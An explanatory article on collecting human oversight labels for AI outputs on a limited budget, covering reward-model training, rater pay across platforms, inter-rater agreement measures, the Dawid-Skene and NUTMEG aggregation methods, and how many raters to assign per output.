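# Human oversight labels for AI outputs on a small annotation budget

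## What is an oversight label, and what does a labelling budget buy?

An oversight label is a person's recorded judgement of an AI model's output, in the form of a verdict, a score or a choice between two outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these labels to train the models, evaluate them and monitor them after public release. Some raters, the people who give the labels, are crowd workers who do short tasks on a website; others are physicians, lawyers or engineers whom specialist firms recruit. A model can write far more text than people can read, so anyone who commissions labels has to decide what to leave unlabelled to stay within the annotation budget, which is the money or rater hours available.

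### One answer and its labels

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers with just a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 says Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. Ramaphosa had succeeded Zuma in 2018, so the shorter answer is out of date.

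A rater can record this in several forms. The simplest is pass or fail, and the answer "Zuma" fails. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's answer might get a 4, losing a point because its caveat is longer than the answer. A score holds more information than pass or fail if raters use the scale the same way, but often one rater gives a 4 where another would give a 3. A preference pair avoids the scale by having the rater pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt. In PRISM, the rater picked GPT-4's. But if both models had named Zuma, the rater would still have picked one, and the record would not show that both were wrong.

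A critique describes the error ("Zuma left office in 2018"), and an error location marks where it is. The error is easy to find in this example, but in a long report or a computer program, finding it may be most of the work. Both kinds of label take longer than a single click, but the developer learns what to fix, and a second person can check the judgement without starting over.

A single verdict is rarely enough to judge professional work, so firms that buy expert labels often use a rubric, a list of criteria that the rater checks one by one. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) describes contractors who use rubrics to grade AI systems on tasks such as writing a financial memo or drafting a legal brief. They work for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data.

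A recorded judgement can be used to train a model, evaluate it or monitor it. Training uses the judgement to change the model, as the next part explains. Evaluation uses it to measure the model. For example, an evaluator might collect a thousand factual questions, have raters mark the answers and report the share that pass. Labels that the evaluator treats as correct when scoring other labels are called gold labels, and an error in one of them distorts every comparison that relies on it. Monitoring applies the same kind of judgement to a model already in use. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 whose title means roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a Mercor contractor under the pseudonym Katya. One of her assignments was to read what seemed to be real users' conversations with a chatbot, many of them apparently from people in Malaysia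 and Vietnam practising their English, and assess how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Such labels could be used equally well for monitoring or further training, but each use needs a different sample. An evaluation needs questions that resemble what users will ask. Monitoring is often a search for rare failures, and most of the labels in a random sample would go to conversations where nothing went wrong.

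### How preference pairs train a reward model

The first stage of training often uses demonstrations, which are ideal answers written by raters, but good ones are slow and expensive to produce. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. Qualities such as tone or politeness also have no single correct answer to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training on comparisons, therefore starts by fitting a reward model, which is trained on labels to predict how raters would score an output.

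The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A and r(B) for the reward of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. As the gap between the rewards grows, the probability that the higher-reward answer is preferred approaches one. Suppose that eleven raters compare the two answers about South Africa and nine choose GPT-4's. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(9/2), or about 1.5. A reward model might give GPT-4's answer 2.0 and Flan-T5's answer 0.5, since sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, or nine in eleven. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would fit just as well because only the difference matters. A reward of 2.0 alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good, and neither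 does a preference pair.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Under this formula, each label pushes the gap by the probability the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice. At a gap of 1.5, a vote for GPT-4's answer widens the gap with a push of 0.18, and a vote for Flan-T5's narrows it with a push of 0.82. Nine votes for GPT-4's answer therefore balance two for Flan-T5's, and the gap stays at 1.5. This is a problem for a small budget, because one careless click on an easy pair cancels four or five correct labels.

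Few projects can afford eleven raters per pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across pairs. It turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA), and in the simplest design the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the lists for the two answers in each pair. This lets a label on one outdated answer lower the reward of other outdated answers that no rater has seen. A few hundred labels cannot determine 4,096 weights on their own, so a small labelling effort relies heavily on what the underlying language model has already learned from text. In practice, developers usually retrain the whole network on the pairs, after replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score.

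Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model may drift towards outputs that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model so that the preferred answer becomes more probable than the rejected one, relative to a reference copy of the model.

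Labels can also come from an AI judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs. Some papers call it an autorater. It can return any of the forms above, from a bare verdict to a written critique. It is much cheaper and faster than a person, but its mistakes tend to repeat. A judge whose training data stops before 2018 will pass the Zuma answer every time it comes up, so asking the same judge again will not help.

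### What raters charge

Prolific, a British platform where researchers recruit people for online tasks, requires pay of at least $8 (£6) an hour and recommends $12 (£9). The buyer also pays Prolific a platform fee, and value-added tax may apply to that fee. According to 2025 research that Prolific cites, the practical minimum is about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 an hour for half-hour studies; below those rates, a narrower range of people signs up. Prolific also cites a 2023 experiment in which higher pay reduced drop-out and improved the data, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. Prolific sells access to these workers and so is not a neutral adviser, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that paying the $8 minimum saves money.

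Above crowdworker rates, pay varies widely. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a compilation of job-site listings from early 2026, gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers, with the lowest quarter at around $20 and the best-paid listings above $100. Mercor gives an average contracted rate of $90 for the professionals it places itself; Angelo reported $86 in January 2026, with individual postings between $10 and $150. By November, Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, found platforms recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more to review AI-generated work and evaluate responses. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives the highest rate, up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, compared with $170 for a condensed matter physics specialist and up to $120 for a software engineer.

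Pay depends on country as much as on credentials. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, who compared rates on Outlier, the platform of the data company Scale AI. Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour for physicians in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These rates are maximums, and actual pay can fall quickly. One designer was labelling videos at $21 an hour when the project ended, and the same work returned days later under another name at $16. The $90 average was reported by a company about itself, but it is a better guide for planning than the $400 headline figure.

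### What $10,000 buys

The number of outputs that a budget covers follows from four quantities:

outputs labelled = (budget ÷ hourly pay) × ratings per hour ÷ ratings per output.

The table applies this to $10,000 of rater pay, before any platform fee. It uses the pay rates above and assumes, for illustration, that a rater takes two minutes to choose between short answers, six minutes to check a longer one, and an hour for a professional document.

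| Rater and task | Pay per hour | Ratings per hour | Outputs with one rating | Outputs with three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, two short answers | $12 | 30 | 25,000 | 8,333 |
| AI trainer, one longer answer | $31 | 10 | 3,225 | 1,075 |
| Professional, a memo or report | $90 | 1 | 111 | 37 |
| US physician, a clinical report | $180 | 1 | 55 | 18 |
| Civil rights attorney, a brief | $400 | 1 | 25 | 8 |

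A crowd label costs 40 cents and the professional's label costs $90, or 225 times as much, because the professional is paid 7.5 times as much per hour and takes 30 times as long. Halving the time a judgement takes therefore saves as much as finding an equally good expert at half the rate. It is often more realistic too, since a buyer can shorten the document, ask about one section or supply the sources in advance.

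There is little evidence on how long experts take. 凤凰网 reports that Katya and several hundred other Mercor contractors wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the material. At three hours and $90 an hour, a task costs $270, so $10,000 buys 37 tasks, before the cost of review. The contractors were writing rather than judging, so these figures don't directly estimate how long a judgement takes. The account does show how far the industry has moved back towards the expensive work that preference pairs were meant to avoid. A computer can test whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies now pay professionals to describe what a good one looks like.

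The counts in the table also limit what an evaluation can detect. Suppose a model passes on 80% of outputs. With 8,333 labelled outputs, the 95% margin of error is a little under one percentage point. It is about 7 points with 111 outputs and about 16 with 25. At a lawyer's rates, $10,000 could not buy enough labels to distinguish a model that passes 80% of the time from one that passes 85%. These margins account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the rater.

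Experts who grade outputs directly have to be paid again for each new model. One legal benchmark that Mercor lists, built by attorneys with the legal AI company Harvey, has 1,749 tasks. If a professional spent an hour grading each task, at $90 an hour, testing one model would cost about $157,000, and so would testing the next. Experts only have to write a rubric once, and an AI judge can then use it to grade every later model, though the grades will reflect any errors the judge makes in reading it.

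### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Researchers call this general problem scalable oversight, and they use the term in two senses that suggest different remedies. Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for a learning system with only limited access to its true objective. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) stays close to that sense, treating scalable oversight as the quantitative problem of making high-quality supervision cheaper. In its example, a developer may want to know whether code written by an AI system contains security holes. Reliable labels for subtly insecure code are extremely expensive, but a developer can still get them by paying a good enough specialist for long enough.

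In the other sense of scalable oversight, money may not be enough. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the term as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It also cites the 2016 paper, but its goal is supervision, whether through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable after models pass human level. The budget formula still gives the number of labels a budget buys, but no longer the number of correct ones, because there may be no rater who could provide them.

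The boundary depends on who is available to rate. Most crowd workers cannot judge a legal brief, so a buyer who can hire only from the crowd faces the problem that Bowman and colleagues describe. A buyer with a lawyer on call can get the brief judged for $90 or $400 an hour. Mistaking one situation for the other wastes money. Extra crowd labels on the brief may only repeat a shared misunderstanding, and elaborate methods for supervising superhuman systems are unnecessary for a question that a specialist could settle in an afternoon.

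### The choices that a budget forces

The choice of raters determines the hourly pay, much of the speed, and which errors can be noticed. Infobae reports that Outlier's cardiologists design complex cardiac cases, review AI-generated reports and rank the system's responses. If other raters cannot read the case, no number of their $12 labels can replace that work, but a cardiologist's expertise adds nothing when the question is who the president of South Africa is.

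A fixed budget pays for a limited number of ratings, so collecting more ratings per output means labelling fewer outputs. Three ratings per output let two careful raters outvote a careless one, but cover only a third as many outputs as single ratings would. Single ratings cover the most outputs but don't show where raters disagree. Some outputs need more than one rating to compute inter-rater agreement, the rate at which raters give the same label to the same output.

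The formula counts every output equally, so it doesn't help choose which ones to send to raters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, though, some labels change a reward model more than others for the same 40 cents. If the reward model already gives 99% to the answer that the rater then picks, the label pushes the gap between the two answers' scores by 0.01, compared with 0.5 if the reward model was undecided.

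An AI judge can label every output while people check a sample, label the easy outputs and pass on the rest, or find the relevant passage so that an expert needs twenty minutes instead of an hour. Each of these affects the buyer's other choices. For example, if a judge handles the easy outputs, the ones that reach people are harder than average, so raters work more slowly and disagree more often, and the buyer may need the $90 professional for outputs that were budgeted at crowd rates.

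## How reliable are human raters, and when is disagreement worth keeping?

The budget formula counts every label as equally good, but raters make mistakes and often disagree. When two raters label the same output differently, a buyer can assume that one is wrong and try to work out which, or can record the disagreement. The right choice depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Four causes of disagreement

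Raters can disagree because of carelessness, lack of skill, ambiguous instructions or different values, and the labels alone don't show which. Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a politician, and raters are told to fail any offensive answer. Four raters pass the joke and another fails it. Of the four who pass it, one doesn't read to the end. Another reads closely but misses a slur in a dialect she doesn't know. A third wonders whether mocking a public figure counts as offensive, because the instruction doesn't say, and guesses that it doesn't. The fourth understands both the joke and the instruction and thinks such jokes are acceptable.

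*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement in language data and traces the disagreement to the text, the task design and the rater. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict. Identifying the cause of a disagreement takes more than a single pair of labels, though a longer record is often enough.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Remedy |
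|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Raters contradict their own earlier labels | Better pay, spot checks, removal |
| Lack of skill | Raters repeat the same mistakes on gold-labelled outputs | Training, or an expert |
| Ambiguous item or instruction | Raters split on particular outputs, then agree once the wording is clearer | Rewrite the instruction |
| Difference of values | Raters stay consistent with themselves and still split after clarification | Record both views |

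The cheapest of these checks is to show raters some outputs twice. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. On a two-way choice, two people with identical opinions who were this inconsistent would agree only 75% of the time. An agreement rate around 75% therefore doesn't prove that raters hold different views.

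Direct figures on how often raters agree about chatbot answers are scarce, because most preference datasets don't publish several labels for each pair. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested their method on only two public datasets because they found so few with repeated labels. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 labels on a small set of prompts, with 25 raters for every item. They report the spread of those labels as Shannon entropy, which is zero when all raters choose the same option and highest when they divide evenly among the options. For pairs of answers, the entropies clustered towards the high end, and on some pairs raters divided about evenly among all the options, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. But the prompts were requests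 such as "Write a metaphor about time", which have no single right answer. Raters would presumably agree far more often on factual questions, such as who is president of South Africa.

### Raters who pass the work to a chatbot

Raters can now use AI to avoid the work without leaving obviously careless labels. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that multiple contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do that work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, an account of the same reporting, adds that some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. One worker said colleagues use AI "all the time". Two of the sources worked for Mercor, which says its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

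HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (roughly, "Inbreeding in artificial intelligence") summarises similar interviews by *New Scientist*. A trainer using the pseudonym Alice said that every company she had worked for banned chatbots and that only the most careless people get caught. Another, "Bob", broke the rule before he was promoted to a job catching others who did. These accounts establish that some trainers at several firms use chatbots despite the bans, but they come from too few anonymous workers to show how common this is.

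*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey about collecting data from people, cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Disabling copy and paste, or showing the question as an image, reduces the practice but doesn't end it. Raters who click on the better of two short answers may be less tempted to use a model, because clicking takes less effort than writing, but detection is also harder. According to International Business Times, the warning signs that reviewers look for include repetitive phrasing, heavy use of the em dash and unusually fast work. Of these, only speed can be checked when a rater submits a click instead of text.

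One contractor who had trained models for several firms described choosing outputs at random or deliberately choosing the worst one, both of which are worse than using a chatbot's answer. Both waste the price of a label, and a deliberately wrong choice also cancels out an honest label.

### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement makes raters look better than they are when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who each pass 90% of outputs at random, without reading any of them, will agree on 82%: both pass 81% and both fail 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

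κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of outputs on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two raters who agree on 90 of 100 outputs can have different kappas, depending on how common failures are. If passes and fails are equally common, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If both raters pass 90% of outputs, p_e is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. In that case they both pass 85 outputs, both fail 5 and split on 10, so when one rater fails an output, the other agrees only half the time. This is a real weakness for a buyer monitoring a model for rare failures, who depends on the fail labels, and the 90% agreement rate doesn't show it.

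Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have labelled the same outputs. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, allows for missing labels and can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average distance between labels that different raters gave the same output, and D_e is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For pass/fail labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Alpha for the second example is then about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. On a scale from 1 to 5, analysts often square the difference, so the distance between a 4 and a 5 is 1, and the distance between a 1 and a 5 is 16.

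Both coefficients mix up ambiguity in the material with unreliability in the raters, as Xu and Jurgens point out, so neither identifies the cause of a disagreement. A kappa of 0.44 could come from one careless rater or from an instruction that two careful raters read differently. In the second case, a buyer who replaces the raters will get the same kappa again.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose a buyer compares two models of about equal quality by asking raters which one answered each prompt better. Assume that every pair has one right answer, and that each rater picks the wrong one with probability e, independently of other raters and whichever model is better. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

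a = (1 − e)² + e², which rearranges to 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

If model A gives the better answer on a share w of prompts, and raters pick the worse answer with probability e, they will pick model A on a share e + (1 − 2e)w. Their errors therefore multiply any difference in w by 1 − 2e. Close to an even split, the sampling error stays about the same, so detecting the same difference takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. A noisy label is therefore worth (1 − 2e)² of a clean one. This equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two raters with independent errors agree.

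When raters agree on 73% of pairs, each errs on about 16% of them, and a model that truly wins 55% of the time appears to win 53.4%. At an agreement rate of a, each label is worth 2a − 1 error-free labels. That is 0.46 at 73% agreement, so about 2.2 labels give the same precision as one error-free label, and the 25,000 crowd labels that $10,000 buys are equivalent to 11,500 error-free ones. Matching one error-free label takes 1.25 labels at 90% agreement and 3.3 at 65%. If clearer instructions raised agreement from 65% to 73%, the buyer could get the same precision with about a third fewer labels.

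Rater errors reduce a label's value more when the true split between passes and failures is uneven. If a model passes 95% of the time, a label with the same 16% error rate is worth only about a seventh of a clean label, because false alarms on good outputs outnumber the few real failures.

The calculation overstates the value of labels when raters make the same errors. If they all paste the question into the same chatbot, their agreement rises towards 100%, and the formula counts each label as nearly equal to a clean one, even though the second rater has added nothing. It also counts every departure from the right answer as noise, which is a mistake for questions of taste or values.

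### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

A buyer with several labels per output can find out which raters to trust, even without gold labels. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an algorithm that estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together. It repeatedly calculates error rates from the estimated labels, then uses them to improve the label estimates.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each label six outputs.

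| Output | Ana | Ben | Cara | Majority | Chance of a true pass, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | 83% |
| 2 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | 17% |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 83% |
| 4 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 17% |
| 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 95% |
| 6 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 44% |

The majority vote is a first guess at the truth. Ana matches it on five of the six outputs, and Ben and Cara each match it on four, so their estimated accuracies are 5/6, 2/3 and 2/3.

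The next step recalculates each label from those accuracies. If output 6 is truly a fail, Ana is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 5/6 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/54. If it is truly a pass, the probability is 1/6 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/54. With passes and fails equally likely beforehand, the chance of a fail is 5/9, or 56%, so Ana's rating narrowly outweighs those of the two less accurate raters.

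The second round scores the raters against these new probabilities instead of the majority vote. Ana's accuracy becomes 81%, and Ben's and Cara's fall to 57%, which raises the probability that output 6 is a fail to 71%. After several more rounds, Ana's accuracy settles at about 80% and the other two approach 50%, no better than guessing. This happens because, as the table shows, Ben and Cara each match Ana on three outputs but match each other on only two.

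This example gives each rater a single accuracy. The full algorithm keeps a table for each rater, called a confusion matrix, of how often they give each label when each label is true. It can then tell a rater who fails too many good outputs from one who passes too many bad ones. Write C_j(t, y) for the probability that rater j gives label y when the truth is t, and π(t) for how common t is overall. Then

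P(truth is t, given the labels) ∝ π(t) × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × C_3(t, y_3).

A rater who clicks at random has no influence on this product. If a contractor reliably picks the worse output and honest raters dominate the data, the algorithm estimates that contractor's accuracy at well below 50% and counts their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

Six outputs are far too few for real use. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled only a few comparisons. A buyer who removed everyone below a cut-off would lose some good raters because they had labelled too little to be judged accurately. The algorithm also assumes that raters make errors independently. If Ben and Cara had copied their answers from the same chatbot, they would have formed the majority on every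 output, and the algorithm would have rated them perfect and Ana unreliable.

### How a consistent minority disappears

Dawid and Skene's model gives each output exactly one true label, which suits a question such as who holds an office. But suppose five people judge whether ten remarks are insulting. Four share one standard, while the fifth belongs to a group that the remarks often target and disagrees with them on five of the ten. Her accuracy against the majority is 50%, so the version of the model with one accuracy per rater gives her votes no weight, just as if she had tossed a coin. The full version might instead estimate that she is strict and treat her "fail" as a likely pass, but the final label is still the majority's.

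In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) addressed this by giving each output one true label per group of raters. Their model assumes that raters report their group's label but sometimes answer without regard to it, which they call spamming. NUTMEG estimates the groups' labels and each rater's rate of spamming together, so a rater who disagrees with most people but agrees with the rest of her group still gets a low estimated rate of spamming.

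Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 150 raters split 80 to 20 between two groups and 500 outputs that each received five labels. As the share of divisive outputs rose, majority vote, Dawid-Skene and three related methods stayed accurate about the majority's views but became steadily less accurate about the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' views. Its estimates of rater competence also correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, an earlier method that models spamming but allows only one true label. A buyer who screened raters with MACE could mistake good raters for bad ones. However, the simulation favours NUTMEG because the data were generated from its own assumptions that there are two known groups and that raters within each agree completely.

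Ivey and colleagues got less clear-cut results with real raters. They used POPQUORN, a dataset that records raters' backgrounds along with their judgements of politeness and offensiveness. They trained classifiers on labels from each method and compared the predictions with the votes of new raters from each group. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than majority vote, MACE or the raw labels. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. The offensiveness examples showed plenty of subjective disagreement, for instance over encouraging remarks that contained swear words, but it didn't follow demographic lines. Raters' values can therefore differ along lines that the buyer hasn't recorded.

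### Keeping the whole distribution

Researchers who treat disagreement as information instead of error call their approach perspectivism. Its simplest method is to train a model on the share of votes, which requires no information about the raters. If raters split 3–2 between two outputs, the label is 60/40 instead of a win for the majority's choice. Measuring the spread of opinion takes more labels than finding the majority, which affects how many people should rate each output.

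Keeping the share matters because models trained towards a single verdict seem to do worst where opinion is divided. Jiang and colleagues compared the average of their 25 human ratings with scores from 56 language models, 6 reward models and 4 AI judges. The correlations dropped on answers that divided the raters and on answers the raters thought were about equally good. Part of the second drop is statistical, since any correlation weakens when the scores being compared barely vary. But a reward model that gives very different scores to two answers raters like equally will still push training towards one of them.

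An AI judge can instead estimate how people would split. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability p that a rater would prefer answer B. For each recorded choice, with y = 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise, the judge earned a reward of

1 − (p − y)².

If 70% of raters prefer B, a judge that always predicts 1 has an average squared error of 0.30, while one that predicts 0.7 has an average of 0.21, the lowest possible. The judge therefore learns how raters split even when each training pair has a single label.

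Training with this reward reduced the mean squared error of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to 0.076. The untrained model had an error of 0.126 when Li and colleagues asked it for a probability. Rescaling the model's internal confidence in each answer by one fitted number achieved much of the gain with less work, reducing the error to 0.084. Training also reduced the model's tendency to favour an answer because of its position. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the trained judge gave consistent verdicts on 89% of pairs, up from 73% before training.

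They also report that 50,000 pairs with one label each worked better than 5,000 pairs with ten. This doesn't establish that a small budget is better spent on spreading labels out, because they used reinforcement learning for the single labels and ordinary supervised training for the averaged ones. The labels also came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, rather than from people. On a separate dataset, the trained Gemma model matched the majority vote of human experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That supports its verdicts but doesn't test whether its probabilities match real divisions of opinion.

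Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether language models can predict how human raters disagree about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers. Where raters disagreed most, the reasoning models predicted the disagreement better than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of the cases where the two kinds of model diverged, the reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the guideline in the same way, while the chat models considered how people with different backgrounds might react.

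For hate speech, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels predicted disagreement best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the real disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. For chatbot preferences, the best large model reached only 0.23 and the small ones were close to zero. On the most divided preference pairs, where the minority held at least a third of the votes, one small model came within 9 percentage points of the human split on average. This is weak evidence of skill, because a model that always answered 50% would never have missed by more than 17 points. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but on this evidence an AI judge's estimate is a poor way to find the preference pairs that will divide people.

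### Weighting training by reliability

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, use Dawid-Skene to reduce the influence of disagreement on training. Standard preference training treats a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote as equally strong evidence. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), runs the algorithm with three possible labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie). It discards the pairs that come out as ties, then weights each remaining pair by how strongly the more reliable raters agree. In the setting they used for their main results, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, more than half as much.

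The larger change comes before the weighting, when many contested pairs become ties and drop out of the training set entirely. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29% in MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,824 pairs.

On MultiPref, adding RGPO to ordinary DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The weights without the Dawid-Skene step gave 42.5%, slightly worse than ordinary DPO, and the Dawid-Skene step without the weights gave 45.4%. Most of the benefit seems to come from estimating which labels to believe. A much simpler filter that dropped the pairs raters had marked as least confident reached 45.2%. For a buyer who can't afford repeated labels, asking raters how sure they are may provide about half of the gain.

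With Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, however, the DPO win rate on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, although other measures rose. Huang and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. HelpSteer2 also lacks rater identities, so they treated each position in the list of labels as one person. If different people filled the same position on different pairs, its reliability score combines the reliability of several people.

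Huang and colleagues anticipate the perspectivist objection. They write that the "true preference" in their model is a statistical summary of conflicting labels, and that they don't mean to force a single correct answer. But training still follows that summary. If a minority of raters consistently prefers shorter answers, their votes lower their reliability scores, and the model learns less from them. A single win rate wouldn't show this loss because it doesn't measure each group's satisfaction separately.

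### What each side can answer

The practical case for a single label is that a chatbot must either tell a joke or decline, and a label recorded as a 60/40 split leaves someone else to decide which. Perspectivists can accept this and still want to record the split, because a developer might reasonably want the chatbot to decline a joke that a fifth of people find seriously offensive. The developer can't apply that rule with only majority labels.

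A stronger statistical objection is that raw shares preserve mistakes as well as opinions. If each rater errs on 16% of pairs, a question on which everyone agrees will look like an 84/16 split, and the dataset will record a minority view that nobody holds. Ivey and colleagues therefore remove the rating errors before preserving the disagreement. A cheaper safeguard is to repeat some items for the same rater, which shows how much of the split comes from people contradicting themselves.

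Group methods such as NUTMEG also require data on which group each rater belongs to. Collecting it with a two-minute questionnaire costs as much per rater as one crowd label, but finding enough people from each group costs more. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, five labels per output were enough for 92% accuracy about a group that made up 30% of the raters, but even fifteen were not enough for a group that made up 10%. With five raters chosen at random, 59% of outputs would have nobody from the smaller group. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting raters to cover each group instead of simply buying more labels.

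A buyer who records raters' race or politics has to store that information safely, and some raters may not want to give it. Ivey and colleagues accept the privacy risk for the sake of better representation. Xu and Jurgens are more cautious, because group membership often predicts individual judgements poorly, and a model with few labels from a group may reproduce a stereotype of it. They cite evidence that race and political attitudes are related to judgements of toxic language, but that demographics don't consistently explain disagreement about sentiment or word similarity. Moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did, so a short question about the value at issue might be more useful than a list of demographic questions. Grouping raters by how they label would avoid the questionnaire, though Ivey and colleagues haven't tested NUTMEG that way.

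Keeping the individual labels, each with a pseudonymous rater number, costs almost nothing and lets a buyer use any of these methods later. The buyer can compute a majority label from the individual votes at any time, but the votes can't be recovered if only the majority label was kept.

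## How many people should rate each output?

A buyer who can afford 3,000 ratings can collect one on each of 3,000 outputs or three on each of 1,000. The better choice depends mostly on what the buyer wants to estimate.

### The arithmetic of an average score

Take a buyer who wants a model's average score on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimate is uncertain because outputs vary in quality, so a different sample would have a different average, and because raters score the same output differently. With N outputs and K independent ratings of each, the variance of the estimated average is

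variance = (item variance) / N + (rater variance) / (N × K).

The item variance is the variance of the outputs' true scores, and the rater variance is the variance of ratings of one output around its true score. The budget fixes the total number of ratings, N × K, so raising K leaves the second term unchanged but reduces N, which makes the first term larger. One rating per output is therefore best. If both variances are 1, rating 3,000 outputs once gives a standard error of 0.026, compared with 0.037 for rating 1,000 outputs three times. Each label is less reliable in the larger sample, but errors average out across outputs as they do within one.

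Repeats become worthwhile when each new output costs money before anyone rates it, for instance because someone has to write the prompt. N is then the budget divided by (cost per output + K × cost per rating). Substituting this into the formula leaves two terms that depend on K: item variance × cost per rating × K, which grows with K, and rater variance × cost per output ÷ K, which shrinks. Their sum is lowest at

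K = √[(rater variance × cost per output) / (item variance × cost per rating)].

Suppose a prompt costs $3.60 (about seven minutes of a trainer's time at $31 an hour), a crowd rating costs $0.40, and both variances are 1. The best K is then √(3.60/0.40) = √9 = 3. With $10,000, the choices compare as follows.

| Ratings per output | Cost per output, with ratings | Outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
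| 1 | $4.00 | 2,500 | 0.028 |
| 3 | $4.80 | 2,083 | 0.025 |
| 10 | $7.60 | 1,315 | 0.029 |

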